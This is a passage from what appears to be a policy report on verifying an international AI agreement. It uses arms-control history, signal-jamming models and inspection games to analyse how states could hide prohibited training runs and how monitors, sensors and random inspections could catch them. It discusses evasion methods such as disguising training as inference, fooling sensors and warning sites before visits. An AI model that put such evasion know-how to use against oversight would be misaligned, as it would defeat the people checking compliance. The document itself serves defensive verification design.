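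All four programmes also compartmentalised information, so each person knew only what the job required. This limits what any one person can reveal, but it causes mistakes. In Cuba, the General Staff forgot to give ships and their Cuban hosts a common password, and one captain turned back to sea when a patrol boat tried to guide him in. Because somebody has to manage the compartments, Gordon advises analysts to look for a coordinating office, such as the Central Bureau for German Rearmament of 1934.

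This advice is harder to apply to an AI agreement than it sounds, because a state that meant to comply would also need an office to collect records from its companies and deal with inspectors, as the Army Peace Commission officially did. A monitor would learn almost nothing from the office's existence. It would learn much more from evidence of what the office did, such as warning sites before a visit or correcting records afterwards, but that evidence would probably have to come from someone who worked there.

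### Insiders and the length of a training run

Insiders made the largest difference in the biological weapons case. Pasechnik and Alibek were senior enough to know what Biopreparat was for, and the two pathologists had physical evidence. Yet the organisation had existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik left, which shows that a large secret does not always come out quickly.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on time. If each insider has a probability p of exposing the secret in any year, and the insiders together accumulate N person-years of knowing it, then

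P(exposure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that 1,000 people knew enough to expose Biopreparat's weapons work and that one did so after 15 years, a rate of one disclosure per 15,000 person-years. Now suppose that 200 people know the purpose of a prohibited four-month training run, which amounts to about 67 person-years. At that rate, the chance that any of them talks before the run ends is about 0.4%. If each person instead had a 1% chance of talking per year, the chance that any of them talks before the run ends would be about 49%.

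The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and insiders do not decide independently, since one arrest may deter the others from talking. But the gap between 0.4% and 49% is large enough to matter even if the exact numbers are wrong. AI researchers change employers, have colleagues abroad and can often find work elsewhere, so they would probably talk more readily than Soviet scientists who could not leave the country. A government breaking a treaty could restrict their travel and contacts, but a monitor might notice the restrictions.

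Many disclosures would come too late to stop the run. If the same 200 people kept the secret until the run ended, the chance that one of them would talk in the next two years would be about 98% at the higher rate and under 3% at the Soviet rate. Late exposure can still deter a state that expects to be punished for a violation afterwards. In two of the Soviet cases, exposure also helped restore the earlier position. American aircraft photographed the missiles on the decks of the ships that took them home in 1962, and the Soviet Union later dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar. Exposing a prohibited model could not restore the earlier position in this way, because inspectors could not know how many copies of the weights remained.

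## Signal jamming

In economics, the formal theory of signal jamming describes a form of deception in which the observed party takes a hidden action to make the observer's evidence less informative. The classic treatment, *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), models a firm that has just entered a market and does not know whether it can make money there, so it uses its early profits to decide whether to stay. An established competitor can secretly cut prices to reduce those profits, and the entrant then cannot tell a bad market from a temporary price war. Even if the entrant expects the price cut and allows for it, the competitor still has to make it, because otherwise the entrant would correct for a cut that never happened and think the market better than it is.

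Jamming differs from accidental noise because it is deliberate. Background vibration affects a seismometer equally whether or not a state is testing a bomb. Jamming also differs from lying, because a monitor can ignore a state's claims, but jamming interferes with the measurements the monitor takes to avoid relying on them. Costly signalling has the opposite purpose. A state accepts a burden that a violator could not bear, so that its rival learns something true. The same action can sometimes serve either purpose. Rasmusen (1997) modelled a firm that manipulates the profits a potential rival sees, and found that the manipulation can hide or reveal the size of the market, depending on the conditions.

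### A model of cheating and jamming

*Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) applies this idea to deterrence. In its model, a state secretly chooses whether to comply or cheat, for example by building a bomb. The rival's intelligence system then gives either an alarm or an all-clear, which is correct with probability α, between one half and 1. The rival decides whether to strike, and a strike destroys whatever the state has built.

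Some states can jam the reading, which turns it into a coin toss. A state knows whether it can do this, but its rival knows only the probability, β, that it can. A state that can jam does so only when it cheats, because an accurate reading will probably clear it if it complies.

Payoffs run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Ma and colleagues leave the four intermediate payoffs as symbols and require only that each r is smaller than the matching w. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

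| | Rival does not strike | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | State: w₁ = 0.6; rival: 1 | State: r₁ = 0.2; rival: r₂ = 0.25 |
| **State cheats** | State: 1; rival: 0 | State: 0; rival: w₂ = 0.5 |

The state most wants to cheat without punishment. The rival most wants a compliant state that it leaves alone, and its worst outcome is to let a violation pass. It also loses a good deal by striking an innocent state. If P is the probability that the state has cheated, the rival gains from striking when Pw₂ + (1 − P)r₂ is greater than 1 − P, or

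P > (1 − r₂) / (1 − r₂ + w₂)

With these payoffs, the rival must be at least 60% sure.

Now let α = 0.9 and suppose that nobody can jam. If the rival struck after every alarm, the state would never cheat, so every alarm would be false and the rival would stop striking. The state would then start cheating again. The only stable outcome is for each side to act unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. The state cheats with the probability p at which an alarm makes the rival exactly 60% sure:

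αp / (αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)) = 0.6

This gives p = 14%. The rival acts on a share q of alarms, chosen so that the state does equally well by cheating and by complying:

1 − αq = w₁ − (1 − α)(w₁ − r₁)q

This gives q = 47%. The same reasoning produces the other two rows of the next table.

| Who can jam | How often states cheat | Alarms the rival acts on | State's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
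| Nobody | 14% | 47% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 10% of states, in secret | Jammers 100%, others 9% | 47% | Jammers 0.77, others 0.58 | 0.82 |
| This state, and the rival knows it | 23% | 87% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

When one state in ten can jam in secret, the rival still acts on 47% of alarms, because that rate is enough to restrain the other nine. A state that cheats without jamming then has a 42% chance of being struck. A state that jams sets off an alarm only half the time when it cheats, which lowers its chance of being struck to 23%, so it does best by always cheating.

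A known jammer loses this advantage because the rival adjusts to it. The rival has to act on 87% of alarms to deter cheating, and the state ends up slightly worse off than if it could not jam. In this example, the advantage disappears once the rival's suspicion, β, passes about 23%. Beyond that point, states that cannot jam are also worse off, because the chance that the rival strikes a compliant state by mistake rises from 4.7% to 8.7%.

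Both sides would gain if a state known to jam could give up the ability, but Ma and colleagues explain why its promise to do so would not be credible. If the rival believed the promise, the state could earn 0.77 by secretly continuing to jam.

Ma and colleagues also find that, as suspicion grows, the probability that a state of either kind cheats falls or stays the same. The overall rate of cheating in the example still rises, from 14% to 18% and then 23%, because more of the states can jam.

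Jamming does more harm when the monitoring is already poor. If α is 0.7, a state known to jam cheats 68% of the time. The rival strikes after every alarm and also after about 9% of all-clears, since an all-clear still leaves a 60% chance that the state has cheated. The payoffs fall to 0.45 for the state and 0.42 for the rival.

### Soviet missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American receivers picked up telemetry from Soviet tests, and analysts used it to work out missile characteristics that the second SALT agreement (SALT II) would limit. The Soviet Union encrypted some of this data.

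US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in December 1978. In a *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), Vance reported that they were close to agreeing on a principle against withholding telemetry where this would impede verification. But Gromyko had not withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. The next day, according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), he told Gromyko that the encryption used on 29 July would break the rule even as the Soviets had worded it, and Gromyko did not contradict him.

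The press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* said that the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, while it was negotiating with the United States. Another report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, said that Washington warned Moscow it would regard the same conduct under the new treaty as a violation.

The treaty that the two governments signed in June 1979 allowed encryption except where the deliberate denial of telemetry "impedes verification of compliance". This left them to argue about which data were needed for verification. A critic of the treaty, interviewed in *Engineer Memoirs*, called the arrangement a "Catch 22". He said the Soviets agreed not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, but would not let those provisions cover what the Americans wanted. When American officials later complained about encryption,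 a Soviet representative reportedly asked them to specify what they could not pick up. They refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of their receivers.

The practice continued into the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claims in *Violating SALT* that the Soviets encrypted more than 90% of the test data from a new missile, the SS-25. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encryption among the violations he cited.

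This history fits the model only in part. The Americans could see that they were receiving encrypted data they could not read, so the Soviet Union was a known jammer. That reputation made the United States less accommodating, as Ma and colleagues would predict. But Reagan had other complaints and had opposed the treaty before he took office, so the encryption may have been more a justification than a cause.

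The model also does not explain why the Soviet Union kept encrypting telemetry for so long if a known jammer gains nothing. A likely reason is that telemetry also helps an adversary judge how dangerous a missile is, which a state would want to hide even if it complied with every limit. But in the model, a compliant state never jams. Open encryption is closer to refusing an inspection, which the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström have modelled separately.

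Negotiators eventually found a better rule, under which nobody had to decide whether encryption had impeded verification of launches with shared telemetry. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, a party that provided telemetry from a launch also supplied the equipment to play it back and trained the other side to use it, according to the treaty annex that the Department of Defense publishes.

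### Muffled nuclear tests

A state that muffles an underground nuclear test hopes nobody will notice, so this case is closer to hidden jamming. When a bomb explodes in close contact with rock, much of its energy melts and deforms the rock and produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, so the seismic waves are weaker. The decoupling factor measures how many times smaller they become.

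Early predictions of how much a cavity could weaken the seismic signal from an underground nuclear explosion were too high. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) predicted a reduction by a factor of about 300. In 1966 the United States measured a factor of about 72 in a test called Sterling, the only nuclear explosion known to have been almost fully decoupled, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Sterling was equivalent to only 380 tons of TNT, and its cavity came from an earlier explosion 14 times as large. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The cavity reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15, and instruments as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

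The Council's seismologists concluded that tests of 1 to 10 kilotons with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 were not credible for the countries that concerned the U.S. government. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. By one calculation for a 10-kiloton explosion, the factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten cycles a second. Monitors who can record those higher frequencies, usually with instruments closer to the site, can therefore recover some of the signal lost to decoupling.

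Real jamming may therefore weaken evidence without making it random. Ma and colleagues suggest a version of their model in which jamming sometimes fails. If jamming worked only one time in four in the earlier example, a cheating state would set off an alarm 80% of the time. A known jammer would then cheat 16% of the time, slightly more than the 14% for a state that cannot jam.

A recent accusation shows how the possibility of jamming affects a state that may be innocent. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that China had conducted a decoupled nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports that Yeaw relied on a magnitude 2.75 reading from a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres away, and said it did not fit an earthquake or mining. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organization,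 which runs the station, found two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500 tons its network can reliably detect, and it could not determine their cause from that data alone. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests.

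According to the Council's figures for Azgir, a magnitude of 2.75 in the salt there would correspond to either a fully decoupled explosion of about 2 kilotons or an ordinary one of about 30 tons. The figures for Lop Nor could be quite different because it has other geology and no thick salt. But anyone who believes China can muffle its tests may attribute a faint tremor to a large explosion, and China cannot easily prove otherwise.

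Better instruments would help an innocent state as well as its accuser. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States has since used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test and improve its ability to recognise one.

### Jamming and ordinary security in data centres

Under an AI agreement, the clearest case of jamming would be a data centre that changed how it ran a prohibited training job solely to make it look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises of this kind against their detector. Feeding a monitor false chip readings would be closer to lying, because jamming leaves the measurements true but uninformative.

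Many legitimate measures also make monitoring harder. Data centres encrypt network traffic to protect customers' data and to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. An operator might smooth its power use to avoid disturbing the local grid. A state may also limit the records it hands over for fear of espionage. Daley points out that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival might store the data and learn more from it later with better analytical tools.

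Such measures can damage monitoring more than jamming by violators alone. In the earlier example, an alarm from a state that cannot jam has a likelihood ratio of 9, because it goes off 90% of the time when the state is violating and 10% of the time when it is complying. If violators jam, the ratio falls to 5. But if a privacy measure scrambles every state's readings all the time, the ratio falls to 1 and the alarm provides no evidence of a violation, even though nobody intended to hide one.

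Monitors therefore cannot rely on motive to decide what counts as jamming, but timing would help somewhat. SALT II banned deliberate concealment but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Under a similar rule for AI, a security measure that a company had used at all its sites for years would be less suspicious than one that appeared at a single cluster soon after the agreement took effect. Timing would not be conclusive, though, since a violator could adopt its measures before the agreement took effect and an innocent company might tighten its security after a theft.

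A more promising approach is to follow New START and specify the information each side must provide. The parties could list the readings that operators must keep intact and let them encrypt everything else. Blocking a listed reading would then be a breach whatever the reason, and an honest operator would know how to avoid suspicion. Daley wants designers to test how much such channels reveal beyond compliance, and to let the inspected state check what the monitor collected and kept.

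This would work best if the two sides had designed the instruments together. A monitor could then say which reading was missing without revealing a secret, which the Americans could not do with their receivers. But the list would cover only declared sites, and it could go out of date as training methods changed. If a new method left its clearest traces in unlisted data, a state could legally encrypt that data, and the "Catch 22" would return.

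### Many readings and milder responses

In the model, the rival gets one reading and makes one decision. A monitor could take many readings during a hundred-day training run, which makes random jamming much less effective. With α = 0.9, a compliant state would set off about one alarm in ten independent readings, while a jamming violator would set off about five. Exactly five alarms would be about 165 times as likely from the violator as from the compliant state. Real readings from one site would not be fully independent, but longer monitoring also helped when Kimpson and colleagues tested a simulated power meter, where disguises worked far less often over a day than over five minutes.

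Repetition can also encourage jamming. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which players acting as an established firm jammed more when future rounds counted for more. Potential entrants sometimes stayed out of the market even when nobody was jamming, so suspicion alone deterred some entry.

*Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) models a longer contest in which a fraudster can invest in a new way to hide and an inspector can invest in regaining her ability to detect fraud. The longer she finds nothing, the more she suspects that her methods have stopped working, until she invests in new ones. Harsher penalties make hiding more valuable, and above a certain level they increase average fraud. Baha finds that more monitoring with a lower penalty works better, because the inspector learns sooner whether she can still detect anything. His applications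 include cyberattacks and smuggling, not treaties, but the result suggests caution about using severe punishment to make up for weak monitoring.

Ma and colleagues also assume that both sides know how strongly the rival suspects jamming. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to know this about each other. When Ma and colleagues let the rival keep its suspicion private, they found an example in which a more suspicious rival did better, earning 0.735 compared with 0.611. The claim that a reputation for jamming hurts both sides is therefore less secure than the claim that hidden jamming benefits the side that does it.

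The assumption that the rival responds with a strike fits AI worst. An attack on a data centre could start a war, and it might not destroy every copy of a model. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspection or the suspension of access to the other side's market. A milder response also changes the calculation, because a mistake does less harm. Suppose the response to an alarm is a visit that does very little harm to an innocent state or its rival but stops a violation as surely as a strike would. If r₁ = 0.55, r₂ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.95, with the other values unchanged, the rival needs to be only about 10% sure before it acts. A known jammer then cheats about 2% of the time instead of 23%.

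That result depends on inspectors arriving before the run ends and being able to tell what the chips have been doing. If the state could also jam the evidence inspectors collect on site, a visit would deter much less.

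## Inspection games

An inspection deters a violation only if it might happen where and when the violation does, and no agreement would allow unlimited inspections. An inspection game models an inspector with limited effort facing a party that chooses whether and when to violate an agreement. The subject grew out of arms control, and Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious studies to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned them.

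### A single visit

Suppose an inspector decides whether to visit a site while the state decides whether to commit a violation there. Neither knows the other's choice, and a visit always reveals any violation. The payoffs below are invented.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | Inspector: −1; state: 0 | Inspector: −6; state: −4 |
| **Inspector stays away** | Inspector: 0; state: 0 | Inspector: −10; state: 4 |

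The inspector wants to visit only if the state violates, and the state wants to violate only if the inspector stays away, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. As in the jamming model, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

If the inspector visits with probability p, the state's expected payoff is −4p + 4(1 − p) from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal when p is 50%. If the state violates with probability v, the inspector loses an average of 1 + 5v by visiting and 10v by staying away, which are equal when v is 20%.

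Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. If the penalty for a caught violation rises from 4 to 12, the inspector needs to visit only 25% of the time, but the state still violates 20% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990) that harsher penalties likewise reduce policing and leave crime unchanged. The economist Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that heavier penalties and a higher chance of detection both deter crime. According to Spengler, of the University of York, Tsebelis showed that Becker's result holds only if the police do not adjust their behaviour in response.

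Tsebelis's result holds only if the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoffs, but it often does. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the fine is income for the operator. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves that share. Penalties between states tend to have the opposite effect, because they also hurt the state that imposes them. A government that suspended access to its market, one of the responses Daley suggests, would lose some of its own trade. If punishing a violation reduced the payoff of the inspector in the table by an extra 2.5, catching a violation would be worth half as much to the inspector, and the violation rate would double to 40%.

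People may also think fewer steps ahead than the model assumes. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from laboratory experiments that punishment does deter, because the participants did not fully anticipate one another. Governments have staff to think through an opponent's response, so they may behave more as the model predicts, but nobody has tested this on treaties.

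### Spreading visits over time

Most treaties give inspectors a fixed number of visits to use over a longer period. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, modelled this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In his model, an inspector may examine a limited number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

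In Dresher's game there are n periods and m inspections, and the state can violate in at most one period. It sees each visit and so knows how many remain. The inspector scores +1 for a caught violation, −1 for an uncaught one and 0 if there is none, and the state's score is the opposite. An inspection catches only a violation in the same period. Write V(n, m) for the inspector's expected score when both sides play as well as they can. Each period is then a small game of its own:

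| | State complies for now | State violates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | V(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | V(n − 1, m) | −1 |

If no inspections are left, the state violates without being caught, so V(n, 0) = −1. If there is an inspection for every remaining period, it complies, so the value is 0. All other values follow from these two cases.

Take two periods and one inspection. If the inspector visits in the first period with probability p and the state violates at once, the expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the state waits, it can violate safely in the second period when the visit has gone, and it complies when the visit remains, so the expected score is −p. The inspector makes the two equal by setting p = 1/3, which gives a value of −1/3. The state also violates at once with probability 1/3. The combined outcomes are:

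| | State violates at once (1/3) | State waits (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits at once (1/3)** | Caught: 1/9 | Violates safely in period two: 2/9 |
| **Inspector waits (2/3)** | Uncaught: 2/9 | Complies throughout: 4/9 |

With three periods and one inspection, a state that waits in the first period can violate safely later if the inspection has been used. Otherwise, it enters the two-period game just solved. The inspector therefore sets 2p − 1 equal to −p − (1 − p)/3, which gives p = 1/4 and a value of −1/2. With three periods and two inspections, inspecting in the first period leaves one inspection for the other two, a position worth −1/3, while not inspecting leaves enough for both. Setting 2p − 1 equal to −p/3 gives p = 3/7 and a value of −1/7. The second inspection reduces the inspector's expected loss by more than two-thirds.

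Dresher found the general formula:

V(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For n = 3 and m = 2, the formula gives −1/(1 + 3 + 3), or −1/7.

An inspector with one visit should be more likely to use it in the last period than in any earlier one, because the visit no longer deters violations once it is used. Over three periods, the chances of visiting are 1/4 in the first, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

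Dresher's model allows only one violation, but a state might take nuclear material in several small thefts and gain the most from the one that completes a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the model to several violations with different rewards. Von Stengel finds that the inspector should inspect with the same probabilities however many violations the state intends, and whether or not some have already succeeded. This is useful because inspectors don't know whether a violation occurred when they weren't inspecting. The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the state would have gained from it.

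### False alarms and announced strategies

In a second model, of arms control in general, Avenhaus makes inspections free but imperfect. If they never raise false alarms, the inspector can always inspect, and the state will comply as long as

chance of detection > d / (b + d)

where d is the state's gain from an uncaught violation and b is its loss from a caught one. With the earlier payoffs of 4 and 4, inspections must catch more than half of violations.

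If false alarms harm both sides, the cycle of the single-visit game returns, because an inspector who was sure of compliance would do better not to inspect. False alarms also make compliance less rewarding. If they occurred 5% of the time and each lowered the state's payoff by 2, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 50% to a little over 51%.

An inspector can escape this cycle by announcing a strategy in advance and keeping to it. Michael Maschler introduced the idea in the 1960s, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls it inspector leadership and treats it as a natural part of the theory. In the single-visit game, an inspector who commits to visiting slightly more than half the time makes compliance the state's best choice. The inspector's average loss then falls from 2 to about 0.5, and the state does no worse. Harsher penalties also become useful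 again, because with a penalty of 12 the inspector can deter violations by committing to visit just over a quarter of the time.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the state complies, each visit looks like a waste, but an inspector who starts skipping visits loses the benefit of the promise. Maschler proposed using a device like a roulette wheel, which both sides can check, to decide when visits take place. Announced procedures are already common. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that under several international safeguards systems the inspected party is told how the inspector will decide whether to raise an alarm.

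Von Stengel shows that even if the inspector commits to an announced strategy, the state complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an uncaught violation and 1/2 from a caught one, while the state gains 1 if uncaught and loses 1 if caught. In the game with two periods and one visit, the announcement cuts the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3, but the state still violates if the visit comes in the first period. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the average frequency of inspections rather than their number, and schedule them by public random draw, so that the state could never be sure it had seen the last one.

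### Better instruments

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several "paradoxes of information", one of which is that the better a verification technology is, the less often inspectors will use it. In the single-visit game, the inspector would have to visit 62.5% of the time to deter violations if a visit caught only 80% of them, compared with 50% if it caught them all. The better instrument would also reduce the violation rate from 25% to 20% if it cost no more to use, but the rate would stay at 25% if it added a quarter to the cost of each visit.

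A better test can increase cheating even when it costs nothing extra. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, gives an example in which the probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test is especially good for an inspector who wants to avoid false accusations, so the inspector becomes more cautious, which cuts the false-alarm rate by 13.5 percentage points and the detection rate by only half a point. The state anticipates this caution and cheats slightly more often. Both sides still prefer the new test because the inspector makes far fewer false accusations. The increase in cheating is small, and O'Neill chose the payoffs to show that it was possible, so the example is a reason to check a proposed system for this effect but not to assume it will occur.

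In another of O'Neill's examples, an improved test catches 76% of violations, up from 30%, and its false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 10%. Cheating falls from 53% to 12%. Yet an alarm from the new test leaves the inspector only 50% sure of a violation, compared with 63% before, because a state that knows about the better test is much less likely to have cheated. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification that left little doubt, a standard that would have led them to reject the test that prevented more cheating.

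### Three inspections or seven

Dresher's memorandum appeared while Washington and Moscow were arguing over a nuclear test ban. His formula shows how much difference it would have made to allow three or seven inspections a year, the numbers in dispute in 1963. The table gives the state's expected gain in the model for different numbers of tremors seismologists cannot explain, with an uncaught violation worth 1.

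| Unexplained tremors in a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The four extra inspections remove nearly all of the gain when there are ten unexplained tremors, but hardly matter when there are 100, where better seismometers would help more than extra visits. Whether an expected gain of 0.37 was tolerable remained the political judgement that Daley describes. Besides the number of visits, the two governments still disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

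American administrations have differed on how much verification is adequate. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted enough to respond in time to any cheating that mattered militarily. The Reagan administration demanded strict compliance with every provision and as little uncertainty as possible. Supporters of the stricter standard, including the Heritage Foundation in *The Verification Issue*, objected that the older one rested on untested assumptions, including that the mere possibility of detection deters violations and that secret violations would bring no significant advantage.

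The condition for deterrence shows when the assumption about detection holds. O'Neill reports that in 1979 the American intelligence community used "high confidence" to mean at least a 90% chance of detecting a violation. A 90% chance deters a state whose gain from an uncaught violation is less than nine times its loss from a caught one. This is more than enough to deter a minor breach, but it might not deter a government that believed one secret training run would bring a lasting advantage over its rival.

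These thresholds also depend on payoffs that the other side does not disclose. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, notes that the basic game assumes each side knows the other's payoffs and the chance of detection. Washington does not know how much Beijing would value an undeclared AI model, and Beijing may not know either. Negotiators could use the game models to compare inspection schemes, but they should not be persuaded by a claim that an exact number of visits would deter a violation.

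### Inspecting AI sites

Dresher's inspector catches a violation only in the period when it happens. A frontier training run lasts for months, which gives inspectors more time to catch it. A visit on a random day of the year has a 27% chance of falling within a hundred-day run at that site. The chance that at least one visit falls within the run rises to 62% with three independent random visits and 89% with seven. By the condition for deterrence, three visits would deter a state whose gain was up to about 1.6 times its potential loss, and seven would deter one whose gain was up to about 8.4 times. This assumes that inspectors recognise a prohibited run when they see it, and that the state cannot tell when the last visit has passed.

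An inspector can expect to detect a violation sooner if the inspected state doesn't know when checks take place. Avenhaus considers an inspector who can make one visit during a period that ends with a check certain to reveal any violation. If the period lasts 100 days and the state can see the visit, the best time for it is day 50. The state then gets 50 days of undetected work whether it starts at once or waits until the inspectors leave. If the state cannot see the visit, the inspector can choose a random day among the first 63, with later days more likely, and the state can expect only about 37 days of undetected work. A site's operator would notice a visiting team of inspectors, but a monitor might sample the site's records remotely without the operator knowing which day it had examined.

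Random inspections also have to be unpredictable in practice. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, although in Avenhaus's model they should break even. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. In the 1920s, the German liaison office gave away Allied inspections on a larger scale by warning the sites. An AI agreement would need to draw sites by lot and keep the result secret until shortly before the visit.

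Some sites should be more likely than others to be drawn for inspection. Avenhaus reports that when some violations are more profitable than others, inspectors should concentrate where violations are most profitable, and violators will too. For a compute threshold, those sites are the largest clusters, which could finish a prohibited run soonest.

Random visits alone would still achieve little across a whole country. If one of 200 clusters hid a violation, inspectors who visited ten at random would have a 5% chance of reaching it. The monitor from the earlier example, with its 90% detection rate, would flag about 11 clusters, and inspectors who visited ten of those would have a nearly 80% chance of reaching the violator. Like the better seismometers in the table of tremors, the sensors reduce the number of cases that need a visit.

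But if inspectors visited only the clusters that sensors flagged, a state that could fool the sensors would escape inspection. Inspectors might therefore keep two of the ten visits for unflagged clusters. These visits would have only about a 1% chance of catching a well-disguised run, so they would deter very little directly. They would be more useful for checking that the sensors work and that nobody has tampered with them.

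After comparing past treaties, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, recommends a similar division of labour, with continuous monitoring of computing and inspectors who investigate anomalies and routinely visit the most important sites. The paper examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the university's Alva Myrdal Centre. In treaties between two parties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. In multilateral treaties, international institutions did the inspecting in 47% of cases, and they used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

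The figures describe what treaties provided for, not how many violations inspectors caught, so they are evidence that the arrangement has precedents but not that it works better. Institutions may also use more remote monitoring because they have more sites to cover. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. At that rate, if every activity were a visit on a random day, a hundred-day run would have a roughly even chance of ending before an inspector arrived.

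Difficulty recruiting inspectors would also limit the number of visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect inspection procedures to need constant revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons have.

Their most distinctive proposal is that an anomaly in computing should trigger an inspection automatically. Treaties often let one state demand a challenge inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally. An automatic trigger is a form of Maschler's commitment, since nobody has to decide whether an accusation is worth the trouble. In the example above, it would also send inspectors to about ten innocent clusters for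 every guilty one. The parties would have to agree beforehand that an inspection implies no accusation, or the first few false alarms could turn them against the system.

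## Counting rules

Nobody can see from outside a missile how many warheads it carries. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union did not let inspectors look inside, so their negotiators wrote counting rules, which replace a fact nobody can check with a number assigned to something visible. The number may be wrong for a particular missile, but a rule can still work if both sides would arrive at the same number and can accept the error.

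### SALT I and the count of launchers

The 1972 Interim Agreement, part of SALT I, counted launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Silos take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph them. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* quotes the first article, in which the parties agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I Text* (1972) shows that modern submarine missiles counted regardless of the type of submarine that carried them, so neither side could escape the limit by putting new missiles on an older boat.

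The United States and the Soviet Union argued even over silos. The Soviet Union built some that it said were for launch control, but the United States suspected they could hold missiles. The 1991 START I treaty later prohibited converting launch-control silos into missile launchers.

SALT I had a much larger gap because it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. In the *Special SALT Brief* (1972), American officials noted with satisfaction that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". MIRVs are multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. By 1979 the United States still had 1,054 land-based launchers, but 550 of them held missiles with up to three warheads each, so together the launchers could deliver 2,154 warheads.

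The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes a common American fear in the late 1970s that Moscow would soon be able to destroy about 90% of the American land-based force by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400 missiles. With ten warheads apiece, 210 missiles could aim about two at every American silo. The article disputes how real the danger was, but a count of launchers no longer measured the threat Americans feared.

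The Heritage Foundation argued that Moscow had left important terms undefined to protect weapons it was about to test. The American brief suggests that Washington was equally content with a count that left out its own next weapon. AI negotiators would be tempted to do the same, since each government would know more than its rival about the methods its own laboratories were about to adopt.

### SALT II and the test record

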